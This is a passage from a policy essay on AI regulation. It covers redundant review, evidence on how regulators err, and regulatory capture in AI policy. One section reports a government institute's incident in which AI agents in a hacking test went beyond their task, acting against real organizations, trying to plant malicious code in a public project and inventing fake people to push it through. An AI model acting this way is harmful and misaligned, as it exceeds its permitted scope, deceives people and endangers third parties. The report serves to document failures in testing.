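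A second judge can reduce error by using different methods from the first. Berger and colleagues studied a system in which a human and an AI decide separately and a second human breaks any tie. Across six datasets, on problems such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, the system was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three humans. In their calculations, the benefit of combining humans and machines shrank as their decisions became more alike. A regulator would therefore gain from designing its own tests and recording its own verdict before it sees the developer's, even if its tests were somewhat less accurate.

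### Taking less care because someone else is checking

The example also assumes that developers keep checking their models as carefully as before. That assumption would fail if, as Adam Thierer worries, the AI Kill Switch Act led companies to do just enough to satisfy the government.

If developers become less careful, the regulator has to catch more dangerous models. Suppose developers let through 40% of their dangerous models instead of 20%, and the regulator, judging independently, still passes 30% of the dangerous models it sees. Then 12% of dangerous models would be released, which is still less than the 20% that would be released without a regulator. The gain disappears once developers let through about 67%, more than three times their original rate, because 30% of 67% is about 20%.

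That is a wide margin, but correlated errors remove much of it. If the regulator also copies the developer's verdict half the time, the gain disappears once developers pass about 31% of dangerous models. The regulator may become less careful too, assuming the developer has already done the serious testing. If both end up passing about 45% of dangerous models, the public is no safer than when developers decided alone.

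Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* gives an example of both sides relaxing. The writer, who once headed a university department, noticed that documents sometimes had glaring errors even after several people had approved them. In those cases, everyone assumed that someone else would read the document carefully, so nobody did, and a single reviewer with full responsibility would have done better. An anecdote can't establish how common the problem is, but it shows that adding a reviewer can make the result worse.

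Scott Sagan made a more serious version of the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article on nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could increase the danger, because one cause can defeat several safeguards at once, guards can leave the work to one another, and managers who feel safer can take greater risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for Sagan's concern about failures with a common cause.

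Some relaxation is reasonable, though. Sah and Stiglitz found that judges should use a looser standard when a project needs two approvals than when it needs only one, since another judge can still catch a mistake. A developer that had refused borderline models because nobody else would check them could sensibly pass more of them to a competent regulator, and customers would get more of the safe ones. But a developer with a release to sell may loosen its standard much further than the public would want.

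A veto can also give developers a reason to build safer models. In the example, a safe model is 4.5 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass the developer's checks, but nearly 13 times as likely to pass both sets of checks. A team that wants its model on the market therefore gains more from making it safe when there is a veto. Sah and Stiglitz studied this effect on inventors. With pass rates like those in the example, inventors have more reason to produce good projects when both judges must approve than when either can. If this incentive cut dangerous proposals from 10 in every 100 to 7, developers could become noticeably less careful in their checks before the public lost anything.

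### Motives, delay and people without a voice

Sah and Stiglitz left out incentives because they wanted to show that organizations make mistakes even when everyone in them means well. Sah observes that if good motives were enough to prevent mistakes, people who work for themselves would never make any. The theory is therefore about error, and it covers self-interest only where that changes how often a judge is right.

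Self-interest can change this a great deal. An examiner who hopes for a job at a developer may pass that company's models whatever the tests show, which has the same effect as copying its verdict. A developer's self-interest can also make an honest regulator refuse too much. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) analyzes a situation in which one side chooses a proposal and the other, which often cannot check it, has to accept or reject it. The second side has good reason to fear that the proposer chose only for its own benefit, so it often rejects proposals that would have benefited both. A regulator who couldn't test a model properly would be in much the same position, and better access would help it approve safe models as well as catch dangerous ones.

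Legislators who don't trust an agency may want to give the same job to several. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, found that this can help when the agencies' aims differ from the legislators' aims, but helps less if even one agency roughly shares the legislators' aims. Several agencies can also achieve less than one, because each may leave the work to the others.

The example also leaves out delay. Each extra judge takes time, and a safe model is worth less to customers if it arrives late. Suppose the delay reduced the value of each approved safe model by 5%. Across the 68.85 safe models that get through, that would be as bad as blocking another 3.4. A dangerous release would then have to do about 11 times as much harm as the loss of a safe one, instead of 8.7 times, for the veto to be worthwhile.

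The example also treats false refusals as evenly spread, but one mistaken rule can block a useful kind of model at every company at once. Sah makes a similar point about political authority by comparing it to invested money. Dividing the money among many independent managers doesn't change the average return, but makes very bad and very good years less likely.

Somebody has to decide how many safe releases are worth giving up to prevent one dangerous release, and the people harmed by a dangerous release are easier to hear from than those harmed by the loss of a safe one. If a regulator approves a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital, the victims know they were harmed and can complain. If it refuses a model that would have helped researchers find a drug sooner, the patients who needed the drug will probably never learn that they lost anything.

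An official who hears mostly from the first group has a reason to be stricter than the public interest requires. Suppose the regulator in the example tightened its standard until it passed 20% of dangerous models and 70% of safe ones. This would prevent another 0.2 dangerous releases and block another 12 safe ones, so about 60 more safe models would be blocked for each additional dangerous one stopped.

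## Do regulators make the same mistakes as everyone else?

That example used made-up pass rates, but researchers have measured the mistakes real officials make. Most of the evidence comes from restaurants, banks, foreign aid and medicines, where many officials apply the same rules to similar cases and leave records that researchers can compare. The officials mostly seem to have been doing their jobs honestly, so their mistakes give some idea of how an AI regulator would err even if nobody on its staff had anything to gain.

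### Tired inspectors

A food-safety inspector visits several kitchens a day, checks things like freezer temperature, and records each violation. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analyzed 12,017 of these inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, one county in Illinois and one in New Jersey. The inspectors had little say over the order of their visits because they worked through a territory by due date and grouped nearby kitchens to save travel. So if the number of violations recorded depended on the time of the visit, the difference probably came from the inspector rather than the kitchen.

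Kitchen inspectors recorded about 3% fewer violations for each inspection they had already completed that day, so the fourth kitchen of the day got about 9% fewer than it would have got as the first. They recorded about 5% fewer if a visit looked likely to run past their usual finishing time. Each violation an inspector found at one kitchen raised the number recorded at the next by about 1.5%, perhaps because a dirty kitchen made the inspector expect more dirt. Inspectors also became stricter after visiting a kitchen that had got worse since its last inspection, but they didn't become more lenient after visiting one that had improved.

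Ibanez and Toffel assumed that inspectors sometimes miss violations but don't invent them, because every recorded violation needs evidence. If so, all these errors are false approvals. In the published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, they estimated that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the time of day didn't affect them and the effect of having just inspected a bad kitchen were doubled. That is a modest error rate for an honest inspector at the end of a long day, but some of the missed violations will have made people ill.

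### Two examiners, one bank

Bank examiners disagree by much more. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many American banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. They use the same rules and rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). Because the timetable decides who comes next, a bank's health should be about the same, on average, whichever group inspects it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the two groups' ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010.

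Federal examiners were much tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of all downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so the average bank's rating got worse at each federal visit and partly recovered at the next state one.

When two examiners disagree about the same bank, at least one of them is wrong, and later outcomes suggest it was often the state examiner. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and banks whose state examiners had been unusually lenient compared with their federal ones were more likely to get into severe trouble later. This isn't proof, because examiners may have been lenient where banks were already weaker.

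Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient with banks where local unemployment was high, and where the examiners' own agencies were short of money and skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks later.

A regulator who is lenient to protect local jobs isn't clearly making an error or acting out of self-interest. An examiner who spares a weak bank during a recession may understand its accounts and expect nothing in return, but she is weighing the town's economy against the bank's safety. An AI regulator in a state that depends on AI companies for jobs and taxes could become lenient for the same reason.

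### Reading the evidence

Inspectors and examiners apply rules that other officials have helped to design. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) tested how well such officials interpret data. They surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, which both expect their employees to use evidence impartially.

Everyone saw a small table of results and had to say which of two conclusions it supported. Some people read that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream, and others read that the same numbers came from a study of how raising the minimum wage affected the incomes of the poor. The researchers had chosen the numbers so that anyone who compared only the most obvious pair would get the wrong answer. 65% of the staff answered correctly when the table was about skin cream, but only 45% did when it was about the minimum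 wage, which is worse than guessing.

The minimum-wage study was also more complicated to think about, so that gap alone doesn't prove political bias. The direction of the mistakes is better evidence of bias. Staff who strongly favored equal incomes were about 6 percentage points less likely than people with neutral views to read the table correctly when it showed a higher minimum wage hurting the poor. Staff who strongly favored larger income differences did about 7 points worse than the neutral group when it showed the opposite. Their politics made no difference to how they read the skin cream results.

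The staff also had to choose between two treatments for a disease that would infect 12,000 people. One would save 4,000 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The share who chose the gamble rose from 22% when the question described the outcomes as lives saved to 65% when it described the same outcomes as deaths. That is a difference of 43 percentage points, compared with 50 for the college students in the 1981 experiment that Banuri and colleagues copied.

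These were answers to an online survey that didn't reward accuracy, and officials may take more care over real decisions. But an AI regulator's staff will often have to interpret ambiguous test results, and many will have strong views about AI before they start. Wording could also affect their judgment, because "the safeguards stopped 95% of attacks" sounds better than "one attack in 20 succeeded", and the developer often writes the first account of the results.

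### Biased citizens and biased regulators

Public choice theory traditionally assumed that officials pursue their own interests competently. Behavioral public choice adds that they are prone to the biases and mental shortcuts that psychologists find in everyone else. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Behavioral Public Choice* describes the behavioral approach as a reply to economists who used research on irrational consumers to justify measures like cigarette taxes but mostly ignored the possibility that governments are irrational too.

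Viscusi and Gayer (2015) argue in *Behavioral Public Choice* that regulators have biases too. Agencies increasingly justify new rules by saying that consumers behave irrationally and need correcting, but a rule written by biased people may make a bias permanent instead of correcting it. Elections don't necessarily help, because a government that follows the typical voter will probably share that voter's mistakes. Brookings (2015), the think tank where Gayer worked, summarized their advice as more caution about such rules and less dismissal of individual choice.

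The experiments with aid officials support the premise that officials are biased too. The conclusion holds best for rules that protect people from their own decisions. The reason, according to an outline of the article on the blog beoutlines (2017), is that people who make irrational choices tend to bear the consequences themselves, while regulators don't. A man who underestimates the risks of smoking damages mainly his own health, so he has a reason to reconsider, while an official deciding for him lacks that reason.

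The usual case for regulating frontier AI is that it could harm outsiders, who would need protection even if the developer and all its customers were perfectly rational. The objection that officials don't bear the consequences of their errors also applies to developers, who escape most of the consequences of this harm.

Viscusi and Gayer's point about voters is more troubling for AI regulation. People tend to worry most about dangers they can easily picture. After one frightening incident, a legislature could order a regulator to focus on preventing a repeat, even if its staff thought other dangers were more serious.

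### Which mistakes officials pay for

An official who approves a dangerous product can expect an inquiry, but she may face no criticism for delaying a useful one. This gives her a personal reason to refuse too often, even when she judges the evidence well. The extra caution helps safety when a mistaken approval could do enormous, irreversible harm, especially if the developer is in a hurry.

Caution makes people less safe when it blocks a product that would have protected them. A model that finds security holes can help a hospital repair its computers or help a criminal break into them. If a regulator blocks the model and an attacker later uses a hole the model would have found, hardly anyone will blame the regulator. Fear of blame can also lead officials to demand paperwork that would look good at an inquiry but does little to make a model safer.

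But officials sometimes lean towards leniency, as the food inspectors and the state bank examiners did. An inspector who records a violation may have to argue with the owner on the spot and face an appeal later, while one who misses it will probably never hear of it. Makofske, an economist at Colgate University, found that inspectors under-reported some violations, by 31% to 90% in some cases, when these were likely to affect a restaurant's letter grade. A bank examiner who downgrades a struggling bank upsets the town immediately, but the bank may not fail until years later, when another examiner is responsible for it.

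Legislators can also change which mistakes officials are penalized for. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can go on sale, was too slow. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, on the condition that it met deadlines. Harvard News Office (2008) describes a 12-month limit for decisions, later tightened to 10, with funding cuts if the agency missed it. The agency also faced pressure from patients' groups, which had campaigned for faster approvals.

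The FDA apparently made worse decisions about drugs when a deadline was close. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then later had more safety problems, including severe warnings and withdrawals from the market. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that officials cut short the final discussions, where they would normally settle the label's warnings and decide how to manage a drug's remaining risks.

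The pressure to decide on time may come from the difference between two punishments. A budget cut for missing a deadline is quick and certain. The damage to the agency's reputation from a bad approval is hard to measure and may take years to appear, if it appears at all. So officials who wanted to protect the agency had a reason to decide on time, even if they would have liked another month.

This evidence is limited because the researchers couldn't assign deadlines to drugs at random. An earlier article on the same subject by Carpenter and two other colleagues had also led to a dispute with FDA officials. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall, since patients got useful drugs sooner.

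Frontier developers would have good reason to ask for similar deadlines, because a delay of a few weeks can let a rival catch up. A deadline would limit the harm from false refusals. But if the regulator lost money whenever it missed one, its examiners would be tempted to approve models they hadn't finished testing. A safer rule might let examiners take longer if they published their reasons.

Officials seem to worry most about failures that happen quickly and others can trace to them. An AI regulator might therefore be too strict with a model that could cause one spectacular attack, and too lenient about scattered harms, such as more convincing fraud, that nobody can trace to a particular approval.

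### Correcting individual errors

An agency can reduce its employees' errors, and the simplest correction in these studies is a better timetable. A food-safety department could send inspectors to the riskiest kitchens first each morning and avoid starting long visits late in the day, at little or no extra cost.

Rotating inspectors also seems to help. Jin and Lee studied restaurant inspections in Florida and found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. After accounting for differences in inspectors' strictness, they concluded that people probably pay more attention the first time they see a place. An AI regulator could change the examiners assigned to each developer every year or two, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

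The banking study suggests that a different kind of rotation, between agencies, can weaken supervision. Before the 1994 law, state and federal supervisors both oversaw a bank in every period. They then began to take turns, which saved banks the trouble of two inspections, and supervision became more lenient, according to Agarwal and colleagues. Replacing an inspector with another who has the same job brings fresh attention, but alternating between agencies with different priorities lets the more lenient one undo the stricter one's work.

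A second reader can catch some mistakes but not others. Banuri and colleagues gave their questions to 81 economists at the British department, who answered alone in the morning. In the afternoon, 78 of them answered again in pairs. The pairs were 12% more accurate on the table of data, though some of this improvement may have come from seeing the question a second time. On the disease question, discussion didn't reduce the effect of the wording.

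The researchers think this is because the table has a right answer, which one person can point out and the other can then see. The choice between a certain outcome and a gamble has no right answer. By the same logic, a second examiner at an AI regulator should help with a question like whether a model can write working attack software. She would help less in deciding how much risk the public should accept, where two people who read the same one-sided summary may agree with each other.

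Written criteria leave less room for personal judgement. Examiners rate six aspects of each bank, and the gap between state and federal ratings was largest for management quality, where examiners had the most discretion. But the gap appeared in all six, including capital and earnings, so precise criteria reduce disagreement but don't end it. Checklists are a popular way to make criteria more precise, although *Do Checklists Make a Difference* notes that nobody had rigorously tested them in law and public policy before its study of food inspections in and around Seattle.

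Publishing reasons should also help, because it lets outsiders find mistakes that colleagues missed. These researchers didn't test that directly, and publication can backfire. Makofske found that some inspectors became less willing to report what they saw when a published grade raised the stakes for restaurants. An AI regulator that published only a pass or fail for each model might put the same pressure on its examiners. If it also published the tests and the reasoning, examiners would find it harder to quietly overlook a bad result.

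### When government tests AI

Most of these corrections need skilled staff, and governments often don't have enough. The understaffed state banking agencies were softer on banks, and an AI regulator needs people with much rarer skills, whom companies can pay far more. Pour Demain's doubts about staffing at the AI Office suggest that the EU has this problem too.

The shortage is worse in some places than in others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models but doesn't license them. It has enough expertise that leading developers let it test their models with some safety filters switched off, but its experts still made a serious mistake in July 2026.

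According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organizations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to press for its approval. The person in charge of the project refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that several of the actions came close to succeeding.

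The causes were ordinary. The staff had deliberately given the agents internet access to let them download tools. They had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by the institute's own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. They had also misconfigured some tasks in a way that would lead an agent to believe it had no permitted way to succeed, and they had no system for watching the agents at work. The behavior began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July.

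These mistakes look a lot like those of the developers, whose own models had broken into other organizations during testing. AISI says its settings had been common practice in tests of frontier models. That supports the objection more than a mistake only government made would, because officials and companies overlooked the same problem, and a second judge is less useful when it tends to make the same errors as the first.

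AISI's response was more encouraging. Its staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then warned GitHub, where the agents had been active, and published an account of their own errors. Google disclosed its models' break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them. We can't conclude from one comparison that public bodies are generally more open, but AISI has no models to sell, so it doesn't risk losing customers when it publishes an embarrassing report.

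AISI also chose what went into its own report, and it plans an independent review by the nonprofit METR. In the meantime, its staff must justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. The institute is adding live monitoring and more checks that each task has a permitted solution, and it is searching its past tests for similar behavior that it missed.

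## Regulatory capture: what it is, how it works and how much of it there is in AI policy

The officials in those studies mostly made their mistakes on their own. But companies stand to gain or lose a lot of money from a regulator's decisions, and many try to influence those decisions. When they succeed at the public's expense, researchers call the result regulatory capture.

Capture could explain how a regulator with skilled staff might still leave people no safer. A completely captured regulator would be like the one in the earlier example that always copied the developer's verdict.

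### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and is "designed and operated primarily ...". He also proposed that any industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control who can enter it. A city that limits the number of taxis, for example, protects existing taxi owners. In Stigler's account, then, a captured regulator is often too strict with newcomers.

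Later researchers broadened the idea to cover rules that are too weak. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. In requiring industry influence, they follow a consensus that they trace to Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research. They observe that most people who write about AI policy still use the word only in Stigler's sense.

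Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture must first define the public interest clearly enough that others could dispute the definition. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the change and did something to bring it about.

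Suppose an AI regulator requires developers to test whether each new model could help someone make a pathogen, and later drops the requirement. That would be capture if the test was worth its cost and the regulator dropped it because developers campaigned against it. It would not be capture if developers showed that the test gave meaningless results and independent scientists agreed, because the public lost nothing even though the industry got what it wanted. Nor would it be capture if the regulator's staff dropped the test because they misunderstood it, without any company asking. If a developer paid the official in charge to drop it, that would be corruption. Bribery can be a means of capture, but *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points out that capture often works without it, through gaps in expertise, the revolving door and control of the agenda.

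By this standard, a lot of leniency isn't capture. The state bank examiners who were lenient with banks where unemployment was high may have been protecting local jobs on their own initiative. Their leniency meets Carpenter and Moss's third condition only if the banks pressed them for it.

The first condition is a particular problem for AI because people disagree about what the rules should achieve. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts which goals would serve the public, and got 14 different answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but the answers also included innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. People who care mostly about innovation could therefore regard the end of the pathogen test as a victory for the public, while those who care mostly about harm could call it capture.

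### Why a few companies can out-organize the public

Capture usually begins when each company has much more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a change to a safety rule would save five frontier developers $100 million a year each, but expose the public to extra harm worth $1 billion a year on average, spread evenly over 250 million adults. The change would be bad overall because the harm is twice the savings, but each adult would lose only $4 a year.

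A developer that spends $10 million on lobbying, and raises the chance of getting the change by 20 percentage points, gains $20 million on average in the first year alone, so lobbying is worthwhile even if the other four do nothing. An adult who spends an hour writing to a legislator gives up time worth more than the $4 at stake, and the letter might not work. If every adult gave $1, the public would have $250 million to spend against the companies' $50 million. But each person can reasonably leave it to the others, so the public never raises the money.

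Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies it to technology law. Dickinson expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules that lawmakers write to restrain them. He would rather leave most of AI to general law, such as the law on fraud and injury, which courts can apply to any technology.

However, the same reasoning applies to a decision not to pass a law. In the example, the five developers would have spent just as much to stop the safety rule from being adopted. If concentrated interests distort policy, we should be suspicious of whatever a concentrated industry wants, including no regulation.

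The theory is also incomplete, because diffuse publics sometimes win. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois put duties on large AI developers. Donor-funded advocacy groups can do work that no individual would do alone, and a frightening incident can draw the attention of millions of people at once. Companies also fight each other. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees warned against treating the industry as a single bloc, because firms come to policy debates with different motives.

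Lobbying is also a difficulty for the objection to regulation. A developer would have little reason to spend $10 million on changing officials' minds if it expected them to make the same decisions it would. Heavy lobbying against a rule suggests that the companies think the rule would change outcomes, although it doesn't show that the change would be for the better.

### Lobbying and information

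Lobbying is the most visible route. Wei and colleagues cite a finding by the advocacy group Public Citizen that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI issues in Washington in 2023. The total number of these lobbyists had more than doubled in a year. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. These figures show who had access to officials, but not what the officials did afterwards. Some of the imbalance is unavoidable, since an official who wants to know how a model works has to talk to the people who built it.

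Trade associations, which represent many companies, add to the effect. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that large companies often have more say over an association's positions, and that a policymaker who hears from the association may think the whole industry agrees. One interviewee, an expert at a technical research organization, thought the appearance of consensus was by far the industry's biggest source of influence.

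Information is a second route to capture, and it works even on officials who seek no personal gain. Developers know much more about their models than any regulator does, and they choose what to share. Wei and colleagues heard complaints that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies publicize selected examples of responsible use. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details. The staffer compared this to debating the military about its own statistics, where the other side knows more of the numbers and can always produce new ones.

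Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety techniques can work as a form of legal influence. Their examples include encryption, evaluation frameworks and alignment methods, which companies present as answers to concerns about privacy, fairness and safety. A regulator that accepts that a technique has solved the problem has less reason to keep supervising. Sometimes the technique has solved it, but a regulator without its own experts has trouble telling when it has.

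An official can be captured through error as well as self-interest. An examiner who would never take a bribe or a job from a developer may still approve a dangerous model because everything she has read about it came from the developer.

### The revolving door

The third route is the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and its industry. It could in theory make officials more lenient or stricter. An examiner who hopes to work for a developer might go easy on it to seem friendly, or she might be tougher than her colleagues to show future employers how good she is at finding problems.

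Researchers have found support for both possibilities. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, and their results mostly fit the idea that lawyers who want private jobs enforce the law more aggressively. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The earlier study of bank examiners found no support for that kind of favoritism.

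One possible explanation is that the employers wanted different things from the people they hired. A law firm that defends clients against the commission wants lawyers who can win cases, and a lawyer at the commission can show that ability by winning cases there. A patent examiner can do a direct favor for a company that may soon be hiring. An examiner at an AI regulator would have both incentives. A developer's safety team would want to hire someone who finds flaws that others miss, but the developer would also benefit from every model she approved.

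The number of possible employers probably matters too. Elise Brezis and Joël Cariolle (2019) found that the top five financial companies accounted for around 80% of the revolving-door movements they studied. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an AI examiner who annoyed one of them could lose many of her job prospects outside government.

In AI policy, the best-known moves from government to industry involve policymakers rather than regulators, since few regulators existed until recently. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. After leaving government, he became involved with Mistral, a French AI startup, and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. Another interviewee mentioned that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, had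 taken a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums.

Both stories show how people can keep their access when they change jobs, but neither establishes that this access changed a law. The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in early 2024, and several expected it to matter more once there were rules to enforce. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

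### A shared outlook

Officials can also adopt the industry's views without wanting anything from it. Experts raised this concern in seven of the 17 interviews, mostly in connection with status. One said politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives who dismiss outside critics as out of date and claim that only the people who build AI really understand its risks.

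This kind of influence is the hardest to prove, because from outside it looks the same as honest agreement. Suppose an official leaves a conference convinced that strict rules would let China take the lead in AI. Flattery or a good argument may have persuaded her. Carpenter and Moss's conditions give some guidance on what to check. If evidence changed her mind, she should be able to say what it was, and people with no connection to the industry should find some of it convincing too.

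None of the interviewees thought officials identified with AI companies the way some financial regulators are said to have identified with banks. The interviews took place before there was an AI regulator whose staff spent every working day with the same few developers.

### What the studies of AI policy measured

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They didn't approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The experts most often named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, in 15 interviews, followed by advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10.

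Most of the experts did not believe that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture had occurred, since Congress was still debating what to do. The study is a good guide to what informed people were worried about, but 17 interviews can't establish how often lobbying works. The experts also had no rules to judge yet, because no government in the US, the UK or the EU was enforcing any for general-purpose AI.

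In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, the revolving door and corporate funding of research, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

The total depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. They had collected 25 while discussing capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of major AI summits and the final negotiations over the AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%.

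The two people who marked each article also disagreed often. Working separately, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled the differences by discussion, which removes simple mistakes, but another pair might well have settled them differently.

A bigger problem is that the list includes conduct that may not have influenced any regulator. Outside of public argument, the most common category was evasion of the law, such as a company ignoring privacy rules or reading them in a self-serving way. Other items, such as exaggerated claims about what a technology can do, may never reach an official. Birhane and colleagues define capture in terms of government actions, but they mostly count company behavior. They acknowledge that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or whether these tactics changed any rules.

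Birhane and colleagues do mention some cases where rules changed, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Industry took part in the drafting, and critics cited in the paper say that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. This comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's conditions than any count of lobbyists, because the critics identify a public interest and a shift away from it, and the companies were certainly involved. Someone would still have to show that the companies caused the shift. European leaders had also begun calling for lighter rules, possibly for their own reasons.

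### Who gives regulators evidence

When an American agency plans a new rule, it generally has to publish a proposal and consider written comments from anyone who sends them. Critics worry that companies could use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea on 2,664 comments from people and organizations to 10 federal agencies, responding to 40 proposals and requests for information about AI.

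In the comments studied, businesses offered less documented evidence than other organizations. Universities, advocacy groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Businesses were no more likely than other organizations to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, including companies, advocacy groups and universities, made more than half of all self-citations.

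This is evidence against one kind of capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with citations. We can learn little from it about other kinds. A company can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and an official might give those more weight than a dozen articles. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, where nobody counts the sources they cite. Tran and colleagues also couldn't tell whether any comment changed a rule, since many of the proposals haven't led to one.

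The study began with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 that were under two pages long, about 80% of which came from individuals. It also excluded near-identical letters from organized campaigns, such as one by artists and small business owners who feared that AI companies would use their work without paying. Earlier research found that mass campaigns like this have little measurable effect on final rules. So when members of the public overcome Olson's problem and write in, they tend to do it in the form that agencies find easiest to ignore.

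Researchers studying other policy areas have more evidence on outcomes, but their findings conflict. Tran and colleagues describe early studies that found little sign of disproportionate business influence on federal rules. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies do respond to comments, and that businesses have more effect than other groups. Alexander Love examined 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text stayed the same. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups while rejecting their requests, perhaps to protect the rule from legal challenges.

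On this evidence, companies have more access to officials than anyone else and sometimes get their way, but Stigler's claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" is too strong for federal rulemaking. In AI policy, researchers have recorded many attempts at influence but very few cases in which they can show that a rule got worse as a result.

### Two opposite charges

People who accuse AI companies of capture say both that companies weaken the rules and that leading companies seek strict rules to keep out rivals. These two charges seem to contradict each other.

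There is more evidence for the first charge. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. They pointed to attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Birhane and colleagues identified 11 arguments that companies and officials used to justify capture, including that regulation stifles innovation and that a country will fall behind. All 11 were arguments for less regulation, later regulation or letting companies regulate themselves.

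Only three of the 17 interviews covered the use of rules against competitors, and two of those three experts doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had no market to protect because their products were not yet commercially successful, a reason that is now badly out of date. The other thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

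David Sacks made the best-known version of the second charge in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI czar. He accused Anthropic of spreading fear about AI to capture regulators, and blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting startups. He was still making a similar case in August 2026. In a more academic version, published in *AI & Society* in 2025 and summarized by Longterm Wiki, Metcalf argues that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit them for economic or political advantage. That seems plausible, since few outsiders can check a claim that a rival's model is dangerous. But the argument doesn't show how often companies exploit the rules this way.

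Amodei replied to Sacks that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted smaller companies, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The second point is weak because the startups that buy access to Anthropic's models are mostly different from the ones that might compete with it, and a company can value its customers while hoping to be rid of its competitors.

The exemption is a better reply, though it protects startups better than mid-sized rivals. Suppose that audits, reports and safety staff cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that earns $100 million, which could easily drive the smaller company out. If the duties start at $500 million in revenue, as the heaviest ones do in Illinois, the smaller company escapes them. A challenger that has just reached the threshold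 pays 4%, which is still 20 times the leader's share. Even for a mid-sized rival, though, $20 million would add only 2% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

A licensing requirement would be a much more effective barrier. If every new model needed a license and the review took 90 days, a startup with enough cash for one year would spend a quarter of that year waiting, while a company with several products on sale could wait comfortably. Sacks's charge is therefore more plausible against a licensing system than against the reporting and audit laws that American states have passed.

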